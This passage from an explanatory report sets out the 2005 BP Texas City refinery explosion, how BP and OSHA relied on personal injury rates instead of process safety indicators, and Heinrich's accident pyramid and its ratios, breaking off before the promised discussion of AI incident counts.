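# Personal safety and process safety metrics: the BP Texas City disaster, the accident pyramid and AI incident counts

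## Personal safety, process safety and the explosion at Texas City

Companies that run oil refineries and chemical plants have to prevent two kinds of accident. Workers slip, fall and crash vehicles, as in any industry, and these accidents usually hurt one person at a time. Much more rarely, a flammable or toxic material escapes from the equipment and causes a fire, explosion or poisonous cloud that can kill many people at once. Engineers call the prevention of falls and crashes personal safety, and the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions process safety. Personal safety is fairly easy to measure, because minor injuries happen often enough for companies to count them. Process safety is harder to measure, because a plant can go for decades without a catastrophe while its equipment steadily gets worse.

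On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The refinery had a very low rate of recorded injuries, which BP's managers had taken as a measure of its overall safety. Texas City has since become a standard example in a long debate about whether the number of small, frequent accidents is a good indicator of the risk of a rare and enormous one. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, where public databases count harmful incidents while many researchers worry most about failures that have not happened yet.

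### Who investigated

BP's own investigators reported first, in December 2005, and stressed that following the written procedures would have prevented the explosion.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) was much broader. The Board is an independent federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents. Its staff arrived the morning after the explosion, interviewed 370 people, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and tested the instruments that had failed. They modelled their investigation on the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which had looked for causes in the organisation as well as the hardware. On BP's point about procedures, they found that operators had deviated from the startup procedure for years, and that managers had let it go out of date while certifying it as current every year.

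In August 2005, while still investigating the explosion, the Board urged BP to commission an independent panel on the safety of its American refineries. BP agreed and paid for the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James A. Baker III. Its 11 members were to assess BP's safety culture and its corporate oversight of safety at all five of the company's U.S. refineries. Under its charter, the panel was not to assign blame for any past event and was to avoid duplicating the Board's search for the root causes of the explosion.

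Because of that restriction, the Baker Panel's best-known finding, that BP had misread its injury rates, describes how the company judged its refineries rather than why a tower overflowed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, however, named BP's inadequate methods of measuring safety as one underlying cause of the disaster.

### The terms and the measures

The Baker Panel defined personal safety hazards as those that cause incidents such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, each of which primarily affects one worker. Process safety hazards can cause major accidents in which dangerous materials, energy or both escape, possibly harming many workers and people living nearby. The definition therefore separates the two by both the source of the harm (whether something escaped from the process) and its scale (whether there was one victim or many). These criteria nearly always agree, but they conflicted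 in an accident at Texas City in 2004.

The usual measure of personal safety is the recordable injury rate:

recordable injury rate = (recordable cases × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 stands for 100 people working 2,000 hours each, so the rate is roughly the number of cases per 100 full-time workers per year. Broadly, a case is recordable if the worker needs medical treatment beyond first aid, loses days of work or is put on restricted duties. BP had about 1,800 employees at Texas City. If each worked 2,000 hours in a year, 3.6 million hours in all, and 18 had recordable injuries, the rate would be 18 × 200,000 ÷ 3,600,000, or 1.0.

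The official American rate, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) defines, excludes deaths. BP included them but, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted, counted a death the same as an injury. If one of the 18 workers in the example had died instead of breaking a wrist, BP's figure would still have been 1.0.

Process safety deals with a different kind of event, the loss of containment, which is an unplanned escape of material from the pipes or vessels meant to hold it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites a British analysis of 718 losses of containment in which overflow was the second most frequent cause.

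A barrier is a piece of equipment, a procedure or a person that stops an accident or limits the damage. Barriers vary widely in reliability, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board uses a ranking of them from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored body that publishes engineering guidelines. Passive barriers, such as keeping a smaller stock of the dangerous substance, rank highest because nothing has to operate for them to work. Active barriers, such as emergency shutdown systems and flares, come next. Procedures come last because they depend on a person, who may be tired or busy, doing the right thing at the right moment. The tower at Texas City had no automatic shutdown and relied mainly on procedures to prevent overfilling.

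A lagging indicator measures failures that have already happened, such as injuries or leaks. It can also count near misses, which did no harm but could have if circumstances had been slightly different. A leading indicator measures whether the barriers work before anything fails, for example by tracking the share of safety instruments tested on time. The main problem with injury rates is that they measure the wrong hazard. A count of leaks is also a lagging indicator, but it at least concerns process safety.

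### How the tower overflowed

The accident began in a unit that raised the octane of fuel components. The unit included the raffinate splitter, a 170-foot distillation tower that separated raffinate, a flammable hydrocarbon mixture, into a light and a heavy part. Pumps fed liquid in near the middle, and a furnace heated it. Light vapour left through a pipe at the top, and heavy liquid drained from the bottom through a valve to storage tanks. During normal operation, the liquid at the bottom was about six and a half feet deep.

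BP had shut this section down in February for maintenance and was now restarting it. Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999, had concluded from 15 years of its own data that incidents were ten times as likely during startups as in normal operation.

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, several safety barriers had failed before any liquid entered the tower. BP had a formal pre-startup safety review, in which senior managers had to sign off that all non-essential people had left the area. Nobody carried it out, because the coordinator responsible did not know that it applied. The tower's sight glass, a window for checking the liquid level by eye, had been too dirty to use for several years. Operators had reported that the level transmitter, which sends the level to the control room, needed repair, but supervisors had put the job off until after the startup.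 On 22 March technicians began testing the critical alarms. A supervisor told them to stop because there was no time, then initialled the checklist as if they had finished.

The night shift began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. The level transmitter could measure only a five-foot span near the bottom, and the tower had two high-level alarms. One went off at 3:09 a.m., at 7.6 feet, and stayed on until the explosion. It did not concern the operators, because they routinely put in more liquid than the procedure allowed, fearing that a sudden drop in level would damage the furnace. The other alarm, which worked independently of the transmitter, was set to sound at 7.9 feet, but worn parts had jammed it and it never did. The night operator stopped filling when the reading was just under nine feet. The actual level was about 13 feet.

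That operator went home early and left a one-line note in the log. The day shift's board operator, who ran this unit and two others from a control room, understood from a rushed exchange that the heavy liquid must not go to storage, and so kept the drain valve shut. Feed started again at 9:51 a.m., soon at 20,000 barrels a day. For just over three hours essentially no liquid came out, though a faulty flow reading suggested that some did. Flow in and flow out were shown on separate screens, and the system did not calculate the difference. At 10:47 a.m. the one supervisor on the shift who knew the unit left for a family emergency, and BP sent no replacement. The board operator had by then worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

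The level transmitter did the most harm, because its reading fell while the liquid in the tower rose. This type of instrument works out the level from the buoyancy of a body hanging in the liquid. Once the body is submerged, its buoyancy depends only on the liquid's density, which falls as the liquid heats up. The reading therefore fell as the furnace warmed the flooded tower. The transmitter was also calibrated wrongly. In the summary released with its findings, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) traced the setting to data sheets that probably nobody had updated since 1975.

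| Time on 23 March | Level on the transmitter (feet) | Actual level (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| End of night filling | 8.95 | 13.3 |
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 | 67 |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 | 98 |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 | 140 |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 | 158 |

The board operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so all of this looked normal.

At 12:41 p.m. the pressure rose. The crew thought the tower was overheating, as it had in earlier startups. They vented some gas, cut the fuel to the furnace and began to open the drain valve, and at 12:59 p.m. heavy liquid started to leave. On its way to storage, this hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, so the contents of the tower heated up fast and expanded. At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top, although the amount inside had already begun to fall.

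The liquid ran into a pipe leading down the side of the tower to three relief valves, 148 feet below. The weight of liquid in the pipe raised the pressure at the valves from about 21 to about 64 pounds per square inch. The valves opened at a little over 40, as they should, and stayed open for six minutes. They were the only barrier that clearly worked, in that they relieved the pressure on the tower, but in doing so they sent almost 52,000 gallons of flammable liquid to a vessel that could not hold it.

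This was the blowdown drum, a 1950s design with a tall stack open to the air. The drum and stack together could hold about 22,800 gallons. A flare system would have caught the liquid in a properly sized drum and burned off the vapour. Amoco's own standard required it to convert old stacks whenever the equipment had a major modification, but in 1997 it replaced this drum with a similar one. In 2002 BP engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, but BP chose a cheaper option. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe. The drum's only high-level alarm also failed because its float was damaged.

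Part of the liquid drained into the sewer. About 7,600 gallons shot out of the top of the stack in under two minutes, evaporating as it fell. The vapour reached a diesel pickup idling some 25 feet from the drum, and a backfire from the engine most likely ignited the vapour at 1:20 p.m., before the operators could sound the emergency alarm. The explosion broke windows three-quarters of a mile away.

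All 15 people killed were contractors in or near office trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum. They were supporting maintenance on other equipment and had no part in the startup. BP required a risk analysis for any trailer placed within 350 feet of a process unit. The team that reviewed the first trailer had no training in the method, so it attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead of an analysis, and nine more trailers followed without any review.

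### What an injury count would have picked up

The faults at Texas City included a dirty sight glass, a jammed alarm, a miscalibrated transmitter, an undersized drum and a trailer badly placed next to the unit that exploded. None of them could have affected the recordable injury rate before 23 March 2005, because such faults injure nobody until they contribute to an accident.

They did leave traces elsewhere, in repair requests, in unfinished alarm tests, and in a federally required study of the tower's relief system that was, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 13 years overdue. Somebody could have built leading indicators from these records. There were also lagging signs of process safety problems, since earlier startups had often overfilled the tower and the same stack had released flammable vapour before.

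Hindsight makes this look easier than it was. In 2003 BP studied the major accident risks at Texas City and listed the top 80. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes in a footnote that the list included neither this unit nor any blowdown drum. So a company can pay attention to process safety and still miss a serious hazard. Some of the underlying causes, such as exhausted operators and signatures for work nobody had done, could just as easily lead to a fall from a ladder, so injury counts might carry some indirect information about them.

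### The burns of September 2004

Six months before the explosion, hot water and steam burned three workers who were opening a pipe joint in another part of the refinery. Two of them died. The workers believed they had isolated the pump from the rest of the system, but one valve was leaking, and a second, one-way valve hid the pressure behind it. There was no bleed valve between the two, so the workers could not check whether the pipe was safe to open.

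The source of this accident places it under process safety, because energy escaped from process equipment, but its scale is more like that of a personal safety accident. A small crew was doing routine maintenance, and there was no fire or toxic cloud. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board classified it under process safety but had to argue for this, because OSHA's process safety rule applies only to a list of highly hazardous chemicals that doesn't include water. The Board relied instead on the broader guidelines of the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which cover all process hazards and treat opening pipes as work that involves such hazards.

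The remedy suggests that the Board chose well, although one could say it was only a choice of which rules to apply. BP's investigation of the burns recommended changing the procedure for isolating equipment and making an engineering change, such as adding a bleed valve, that would let workers verify that a pipe was safe. The refinery's leader said in a review that the crew had locked out the pump according to established procedures and had broken no work rules, and if that is right, following the rules more strictly would not have protected them.

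BP nevertheless drew a different lesson. In an October 2004 presentation, the refinery's leader described the site's safety problems to BP's senior executives as mainly casual compliance and a tolerance of personal risk. To address them, the leader presented two programmes, "Compliance Delivery", which held workers to the site's rules, and "Just Culture", which set out the discipline for breaking them.

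The refinery had two other major accidents that year. In March a furnace pipe ruptured, causing a fire that did $30 million of damage but killed no one. In May a contractor died in a fall inside a tower. Under BP's method, the fall adds one case to the injury rate, the burns add three, and the fire adds none unless it hurt someone badly enough to need treatment.

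## How BP and its regulator read safety from injury rates

BP's chief executive for refining and marketing visited Texas City in July 2004, four months after the furnace fire and two months after the contractor's fatal fall. The refinery's managers reported that its recordable injury rate was the "best ever". They may well have been right, because a fire that injures nobody doesn't raise the rate and a death adds at most one case. Before the explosion, the refinery's rate was a third of the industry average, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

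The Baker Panel concluded that BP's executives took reassurance from the injury rates at all five of its American refineries. The rates were better than the industry's and kept improving, and the executives took this to mean that process safety was acceptable too. The panel called the result "a false sense of confidence". It also attributed this confidence to the executives' weak grasp of process safety and to their belief that several new engineering standards they had approved were dealing with the hazards.

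### The evidence behind the finding

During 2006 the Baker Panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people, from hourly workers to BP's group chief executive, and reviewed more than 340,000 pages of documents, about half of them from Texas City. They surveyed the workforce of all five refineries, and 7,451 of 10,298 people responded. Technical consultants spent two weeks at each of the other four refineries. At Texas City the panel relied largely on an audit BP had already agreed to in a settlement with OSHA.

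The panel could not compel anyone to hand over documents, and nobody it interviewed was under oath. BP's lawyers sat in on the interviews with senior managers. BP also declined to provide individual managers' performance contracts, though it supplied examples or described their contents. The panel had no comparable data from other companies, so it could not say how BP compared with its competitors, but it suspected that many of them relied on injury rates in the same way. Most of these limitations do little to weaken the finding on measurement, which rests on BP's own reports and on what its executives said they had believed.

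The panel compared the measures in three annual reports, each written for a higher level of the company than the last. The days-away rate in the table counts injuries that keep someone off work. Action-item closure means completing the corrective actions that BP had assigned after events such as audits and accidents.

| BP report for 2005 | Injury and driving measures | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
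| Refining business | Deaths, days-away rate, recordable injury rate, vehicle accident rate | Four environmental measures, including oil spills of about a barrel or more |
| Refining and marketing segment | Three counts of deaths, days-away rate, recordable injury rate, two vehicle accident rates | Action-item closure, two measures of spills, completion of a health programme |
| Committee of the board of directors | Deaths, days-away rate, recordable injury rate | Uncontrolled releases, greenhouse gas emissions, fines and penalties |

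The Baker Panel judged only two measures in the segment's report relevant to process safety, action-item closure and the count of smaller oil spills, and it found none in the report to the board's committee. The second judgment seems a little harsh, because the committee's list includes uncontrolled releases, and the panel elsewhere treats their number as a lagging indicator of process safety. All three reports cover the year of the explosion, and BP wrote at least two of them in 2006, so they cannot show directly what executives were reading beforehand. If anything, they show how strong BP's habit of judging safety by injury rates was. In June 2005, three months after the explosion, BP wrote a paper on its "safety story", and the figures in it were again rates of deaths and injuries. For the earlier years, the panel had its interviews and the refineries' business plans, in which the only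 safety indicators up to 2005 were the days-away rate and the recordable injury rate.

BP also combined the refineries' data before reporting them to the segment, which could hide a bad trend at one site. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that in its report on risks for 2004, the segment told the group chief executive of "real advancements" in health and safety but left out the three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City that year.

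BP had sensible reasons for tracking injuries. In 2003, road accidents caused 70% of the deaths among its employees and contractors, and the company responded with a driving standard for all its businesses. The law required American companies to record injuries, so the figures were already available, and oil companies routinely compared them. There was no such common measure for process safety. The Baker Panel thought BP's work on personal safety had achieved some success, but criticised the company for looking at almost nothing else.

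### The warning from Grangemouth

In 2000 BP had three serious incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland: a large fire and two major plant upsets. The UK regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published its investigation in 2003. In passages the Baker Panel quotes, the regulator found that BP had drawn incorrect conclusions about its performance from injury rates and had no key indicators for losses of containment. BP accepted this and told the regulator that the days-away rate could obscure other factors and give "a false sense of security" if the trend was improving. The panel wrote nearly the same thing about Texas City in 2007.

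In 2004 three of BP's senior process safety engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article on the lessons of Grangemouth. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes it at some length. The engineers advised other companies to develop separate indicators for major hazards, and wrote that traditional measures such as days away from work were not a good indication of process safety.

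In mid-2003, BP's central safety staff told the board's committee that they would monitor two new measures across the company: the number of losses of containment and the percentage of planned inspections that were overdue. The following year's report to the committee contained neither, according to the Baker Panel, although it did count serious incidents involving equipment integrity.

It is therefore hard to say whether BP "knew" that injury rates were a bad guide. The panel writes in one place that BP had learned this from Grangemouth, and in another that executives understood it only after the Texas City explosion. Both could be true of a company that size, where the engineers who had learned the lesson did not set the budgets or bonuses. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that a number of managers, including senior executives, had little awareness of the lessons of Grangemouth.

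### Leaks and inspections at Texas City

The Texas City refinery did collect figures on process safety. The Baker Panel obtained the refinery's counts of leaks and overdue inspections, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported how many process safety actions (repairs and changes required by earlier reviews) the refinery had completed.

| Texas City refinery | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
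| Reported losses of containment | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Overdue inspections, total | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |
| – relief valves | 1,191 | 565 | 263 |
| – pressure vessels | not available | 548 | 696 |
| – storage tanks | 58 | 9 | 342 |
| – pipe thickness checks | not available | 519 | 487 |
| Process safety actions completed | 95% | not given | 79% |

Losses of containment rose by 52% in two years, while managers were celebrating the injury rate. The leak figures have weaknesses, though. They count reported leaks, and people who start looking harder will report more of them. They also count a minor leak and a large release equally. However, a separate study in 2002 had already reported serious concern about the number of hydrocarbon releases at the site, more than 80 over 2000 and 2001, so the worry did not begin with a change in reporting.

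The inspection figures seem at first to show the opposite, because the total number overdue fell by 15% between 2002 and 2004. But the 2002 total is 856 higher than the sum of the categories listed under it, and BP had no separate figures for vessels or pipe thickness that year, so the two totals may not cover the same things. Most of the improvement was in relief valves. Between 2003 and 2004, the number of overdue inspections grew by about a quarter for pressure vessels and rose from 9 to 342 for tanks. The refinery did not track overdue inspections of whole piping systems at all.

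So an executive who had asked for process safety indicators in 2004 would have received a mixed set, with many more leaks, fewer completed actions and a smaller inspection backlog. These are harder to interpret than a single falling rate. The relief valve figures may describe a real improvement. But this year's inspections do not undo the last ten years of corrosion, so the backlog can shrink for some time while leaks increase.

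The Baker Panel had trouble with the other refineries' figures too. The refinery at Whiting, Indiana, gave it inconsistent inspection data three times. Cherry Point in Washington state reported almost no overdue inspections between 2000 and 2006, yet the panel's consultants found several vessels and numerous pipes there that were past their inspection dates. Some sites counted a piping system as one inspection, while others counted every point where they measured the thickness of the pipe wall, and a system can have thousands of these points. Injury rates had official definitions and years of use behind them, which helps to explain why busy executives trusted them more, although it does not make them relevant to explosions.

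In an August 2004 presentation described by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the process safety manager told the plant's managers that Texas City had lost $136 million to process safety accidents so far that year, more than 90% of such losses in all of BP's refining. The manager added that process safety was easy to ignore because the accidents, though severe, were infrequent.

### What the bonuses rewarded

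Everyone at the refinery took part in an annual bonus plan, and executives in London approved the payouts. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, measures of "cost leadership" made up 50% of the bonus and safety made up 10%. In 2003 and 2004 the recordable injury rate was the only safety measure in the plan.

Under a plan like this, a manager who postpones the repair of a level transmitter saves money this year, which helps with half of the bonus. The safety part does not suffer unless the faulty transmitter injures someone before the year ends. But a worker who reports a cut that needs stitches slightly reduces the safety part for everyone. The plan gave people small incentives to avoid injuries and to leave them unreported, and a much larger incentive to spend less. BP's own investigators found no direct evidence that anyone at Texas City deliberately hid injuries, but they thought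 the bonus might have discouraged reporting. Nobody has established that it did, but if so, the refinery's excellent injury rate made even personal safety look better than it was.

Managers also had individual performance contracts, in which health, safety and the environment together usually counted for less than 20% of the weighting. The safety measures were deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents. The Texas City manager's contract for 2005 set targets for recordable injuries, severe vehicle accidents, oil spills and greenhouse gases. The Baker Panel thought that only the oil spill target was even arguably connected with process safety.

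The bonus formula included the completion of process safety actions until BP removed it in 2003, which allows a rough before-and-after test of these incentives. The refinery completed 95% of the actions in 2002 and 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%, and the process safety manager linked the drop to the change in the formula. At the end of 2004, only 33% of the actions that followed from investigations of process safety incidents were complete.

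It is a weak test because it rests on one site and two annual figures, and the budget was under pressure at the same time. The 95% may also overstate how much work was properly done, since the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found a widespread habit at the refinery of ticking boxes for work that nobody had properly done, and a bonus for completing actions encourages that. Still, the manager's explanation fits the order of events, and BP evidently gave it some weight, because in 2005 Texas City put the completion of process safety actions back into the bonus. It also added a measure called "Great Days", which counted days without a recordable injury, an environmental incident or an effect on the community. The Baker Panel considered this new measure still mostly one of personal safety.

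The 2004 deaths did not lower bonus payouts. In March 2005 the refinery's leader thanked supervisors for their safety efforts, which had led the vice president for refining to raise the site's bonus scores.

### The Telos survey and the decision to wait

Late in 2004 the refinery's leader, who wanted the "brutal facts", hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, to assess the site's safety culture. Telos surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112 and reported in January 2005. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the consultants found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and said they had never seen such intense worry among the people who worked closest to the equipment. Workers thought their managers cared too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. Experienced contractors named specific hazards that they said other plants in the area would not have.

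The consultants' explanation was that injuries, like budgets, immediately affected how a manager was judged. Neglected equipment might not fail until somebody else was in charge, so saving money on it was more acceptable. Managers at Texas City changed often, and the Baker Panel counted eight in six years.

Unlike the injury rate, the Telos survey did pick up the danger, because it asked workers about it. This evidence calls for some caution, since the survey is famous for having come just before a disaster, and accident reports don't cover frightened workforces at plants that never exploded. But Telos had other clients to compare Texas City with, and the workers had specific fears about worn equipment, thin staffing and poor training, all of which contributed to the accident in March.

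The refinery's leaders accepted the report. In February 2005 they presented its main findings to two BP vice presidents. They also presented the three deaths of 2004, the poor completion of process safety actions and a "D" grade for equipment availability. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader summarised the survey in a message to supervisors. In the same message, the leader said that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever" and that the refinery had made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004.

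According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP's vice president for health and safety in refining later told investigators that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because the injury rates had improved. This statement matters more than any of the tables because it connects the injury rate to a particular decision. However, it is one person's account, given after 15 people had died, and misreading a number is less embarrassing for a company than refusing to spend money. The statement does fit what BP's managers wrote to one another before the explosion, when they had no accident to explain and so less reason to blame the injury rates.

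### OSHA's choice of inspections

OSHA, the federal agency that inspects American workplaces, had a warning similar to BP's at Grangemouth. In 1985 and 1986 it tried 40 special inspections at chemical plants and concluded that finding potential catastrophes required a different approach from checking compliance with ordinary safety rules. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips 66 chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. In its report to the President, OSHA noted that the petrochemical industry had fewer recorded injuries than the rest of manufacturing, and promised a way of choosing inspections that would take the risk of catastrophe into account.

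In 1992 OSHA issued a rule on process safety and designed a comprehensive inspection to go with it. Inspectors were to check that a plant had the required safety programmes, that the programmes met the rule and, through interviews and observation, that people followed them. An inspection could last weeks or months. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted these inspections from 1995 to March 2005 in eight selected industries, which had about 2,800 plants in total. Federal OSHA carried out nine planned inspections, none at a refinery. States that run their own workplace safety agencies carried out 48, including six at refineries.

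Federal inspectors did make 21 unplanned process safety inspections at refineries after accidents, complaints or referrals, though such visits are usually shorter and narrower than planned ones. OSHA also made one planned process safety inspection at Texas City itself, in 1998, under a local programme that the Board counts separately. OSHA's records show ten deaths at the site over 20 years, during which the agency collected $77,860 in penalties. After the explosion it found more than 300 violations and fined BP $21 million. A thorough inspection in 2003 or 2004 would presumably have found many of the same violations.

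The U.S. Chemical Safety Board argued that OSHA had made much the same mistake as BP. OSHA chose workplaces for its general inspections largely by their injury rates. In the 1990s it began to collect these rates for individual sites, which probably gave them even more weight. A refinery with a third of the average rate would have seemed a low priority for inspection.

But this explains only part of what happened, because OSHA did not choose plants for the comprehensive inspections by their injury rates. Each of its ten regional offices was supposed to nominate five plants a year based on their past incidents, the toxicity of their chemicals and their previous inspections. That would have produced 50 candidates a year, but OSHA inspected about one. The more obvious problem was a lack of inspectors. An OSHA official told the Board that the country's only fully trained and experienced process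 safety team was in Houston and had three or four members. Britain had 105 inspectors for its major hazard sites and spent between 80 and 150 days a year inspecting each of its nine refineries.

OSHA used injury rates to choose sites for its ordinary inspections, which led it away from places like Texas City, and it rarely carried out the special inspections that should have made up for this. The industry's low injury rates may have made it easier for the agency to accept having so few specialists, but the Board offers no direct evidence of that, nothing comparable to the statement by BP's vice president.

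### Whether cost-cutting explains it better

A sceptic could likewise argue that BP's problem was money and that the talk about indicators is a distraction, because BP had plenty of information. In 2002 a new director of the Texas City site thought its equipment was "in complete decline" and ordered a study, which went to executives in London. The study warned of a possible major accident. It rated the refinery's personal safety as excellent but found serious gaps in its process safety, so somebody at BP was already drawing the distinction that the Baker Panel would draw five years later.

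A second study that year attributed the refinery's poor condition to a decade of reduced spending on maintenance. According to the study's figures, reported by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, capital spending fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000, and maintenance spending fell by 41% over much of the same period. Amoco made many of these cuts, but in 1999, just after the merger, BP told its refineries to reduce their fixed costs by 25%. One refinery's leader considered this unsafe and refused to make the full cut. Texas City cut 23% in a year, partly by reducing maintenance, inspection staff, training courses and fire drills. In late 2004, BP asked for another 25% off the following year's budget, and Texas City's leader won back less than half of it.

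Some of the documents suggest that managers knew they were trading safety for savings. In July 2004 the refinery presented a strategy of relying where possible on people and procedures instead of new equipment, and acknowledged that this would save capital and could increase risk. After Grangemouth, BP's engineers had also written that the company "unofficially sacrificed" safety to cost reductions. On this view, executives would have learned from better indicators only what they already knew from two studies and a survey, and would have done no more about it.

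Executives can discount bad news from a study when they have good news from elsewhere, and BP's injury rate regularly provided good news. The Baker Panel observed that BP usually saw no short-term harm from its job cuts, and so apparently believed that its refineries still had the people they needed. A falling injury rate encourages this belief. If a refinery dismisses inspectors and has its best injury figures ever the next year, the inspectors seem to have been unnecessary. The injury rate therefore gave executives who wanted to save money a respectable reason to think they could do so safely, and the vice president's statement suggests that they used this reason at least once.

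BP increased the refinery's maintenance spending by a third over 2003 and 2004, although much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. The company seems to have put money into the refinery late and reluctantly, and it could take its injury rate as a sign that the spending was not urgent.

Separating the two explanations properly would require a refinery under the same financial pressure whose executives watched leaks instead of injuries. The closest available comparison is between BP's five American refineries, which all used a similar system of injury measures. In the Baker Panel's survey, 54% of operators at the Toledo refinery in Ohio disagreed that management showed by its actions, and not just with slogans, that process safety was a high priority. The figure was 29% at Texas City and 12% at Cherry Point. The measures cannot explain that difference. BP acquired Cherry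 Point in 2000 when it bought another oil company, ARCO, and the panel believed that the refinery's good safety culture largely predated the purchase. So a refinery could use injury-based measures and still have a good safety culture. Even at Cherry Point, though, the consultants found overdue inspections that were missing from the refinery's own figures. The survey also took place in May 2006, more than a year after the explosion, when Texas City was getting a great deal of attention.

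The drop in the inspection backlog after the accident is not useful evidence either. The backlog fell from 1,788 to 133 during 2005, but Texas City also had new funding, new bonus measures and federal inspectors on site that year.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board listed both BP's preoccupation with personal safety and its budget cuts among the root causes, and did not rank them. The Baker Panel found that BP had not always provided enough resources, but said it lacked the information to decide whether the company had ever intentionally withheld safety funding to save money. Panel member Bowman (2007) repeated this to Congress in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. “Skip” Bowman*, two days after the Board published its report.

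There is good evidence that BP's executives treated injury rates as proof of process safety, which those rates did not measure, and fairly good evidence that this helped them put off acting on Texas City. The evidence does not show that they would have paid for the repairs if they had been watching the right figures. It is also uncertain how much BP spent on process safety. When the panel asked, BP replied that it generally had no separate budgets for it, because it combined this spending with environmental and other costs.

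## Heinrich's accident pyramid and the claims inside it

Long before Texas City, many companies believed that few small accidents meant few large ones. Michael Taubitz, global safety director at General Motors in the late 1980s, and his colleagues noticed that the dangers killing the company's workers had nothing to do with the sprains and strains in its injury reports. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Taubitz recalls that they struggled to convince senior managers, who trusted the triangle from Heinrich's 1931 book.

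Herbert William Heinrich published his accident triangle in *Industrial Accident Prevention*, which went through four editions between 1931 and 1959. The triangle has 300 accidents without injury at the bottom, 29 minor injuries above them and one major injury at the top. Later writers often draw it as a pyramid.

### Where the ratio came from

Heinrich was an engineer at the Travelers Insurance Company in Hartford, Connecticut. From 1911, American states began requiring employers to compensate injured workers, and employers bought insurance against the cost. Insurers therefore had good reason to prevent accidents. Carsten Busch, a safety adviser who has written a book about Heinrich, described this background in *Revisiting Heinrich's impact on safety*, from Safety Labs by Slice. He said Travelers employed more than 400 safety engineers to inspect its customers' plants and investigate accidents.

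Heinrich explained the reasoning behind the pyramid in *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, a paper he presented to insurance statisticians. He separated the cause, the accident and the injury. For example, a worker does something unsafe (the cause), collides with a fixed object (the accident) and breaks an arm (the injury). On another day, the same collision might have left a bruise or no mark. If the outcome is largely luck, an engineer can learn as much from the harmless collisions as from the one that broke an arm, and there are many more harmless ones.

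In the same paper Heinrich complained that the insurers' statistics did not record causes. If a worker disobeyed instructions, took the guard off a lathe and was hurt, the insurer filed the case under metal-working machines, lathes and gears, though Heinrich thought the real cause was disregard of instructions. So by Heinrich's account, nobody could have used the industry's standard codes to tell whether minor and major injuries had the same causes, and Heinrich would have had to work that out from the individual files.

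How far this happened is unclear. The first three editions of the book trace the ratio to "a most interesting and absorbing study" and give no number of cases. The fourth, published 28 years after the first, mentions more than 5,000. The book also draws on 75,000 other cases, but according to *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011), Heinrich used those for another famous figure, that unsafe acts by workers cause 88% of accidents.

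The category names are misleading. A "major injury" in Heinrich's book is any case reported to an insurer or the state's compensation commissioner, and Heinrich noted that most of these were not deaths, fractures or amputations. A minor injury is a scratch, bruise or cut that needs only first aid. A no-injury accident is an unplanned event, such as a slip or a flying object, that could have hurt someone or damaged something.

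Manuele points out that almost every injury OSHA now counts as recordable would be a major injury by this definition. BP's recordable injury rate therefore measured the top of Heinrich's pyramid, which has no level for an explosion that kills 15 people. Safety professionals often miss this. One safety director told others in the profession that a year with one death and 30 injuries that kept people off work had confirmed Heinrich's ratio, although all 31 cases belong in the top category.

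### Bird's ratio and others

In the 1960s Frank Bird and George Germain added a level for property damage and arrived at a ratio of 1 to 10 to 30 to 600. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) lists this ratio alongside Heinrich's and two British ratios from the 1970s, one from 50 plants of a multinational company and the other from reports by 2,000 enterprises.

| Study | Most severe level | Minor injuries | First aid only | Property damage | No injury |
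|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | 1 major injury | 29 | – | – | 300 |
| Bird and Germain, 1969 | 1 major injury | 10 | – | 30 | 600 |
| Fletcher, 1972 | 1 major injury | 19 | – | counted with no injury | 175 |
| Tye, 1975 | 1 death | 3 | 50 | 80 | 400 |

The rows measure somewhat different things. The most severe level is a death in one study and may be a few stitches in another. Even Bird and Germain's 30 cases of property damage appear as "near misses" in the 1996 version of their pyramid.

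Figures for individual industries differ much more. For each injury that employers had to report to the British authorities, there were 126 accidents without injury in oil production and 3,569 in construction. Some of this gap may come from differences in how thoroughly the industries recorded these accidents. In any case, a single ratio would be badly wrong for at least one of the two industries.

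According to Rebbitt's summary, Bird and Germain also wrote in *Practical Loss Control Leadership* that a company which reported, investigated and prevented its minor accidents could shrink the whole pyramid and reduce its serious accidents in proportion.

### Three claims in one picture

People who cite the pyramid may be claiming any of three things:

- Minor accidents are much more common than severe ones.
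- Minor and severe accidents have the same causes, so removing the causes of one prevents the other. This is the common-cause claim.
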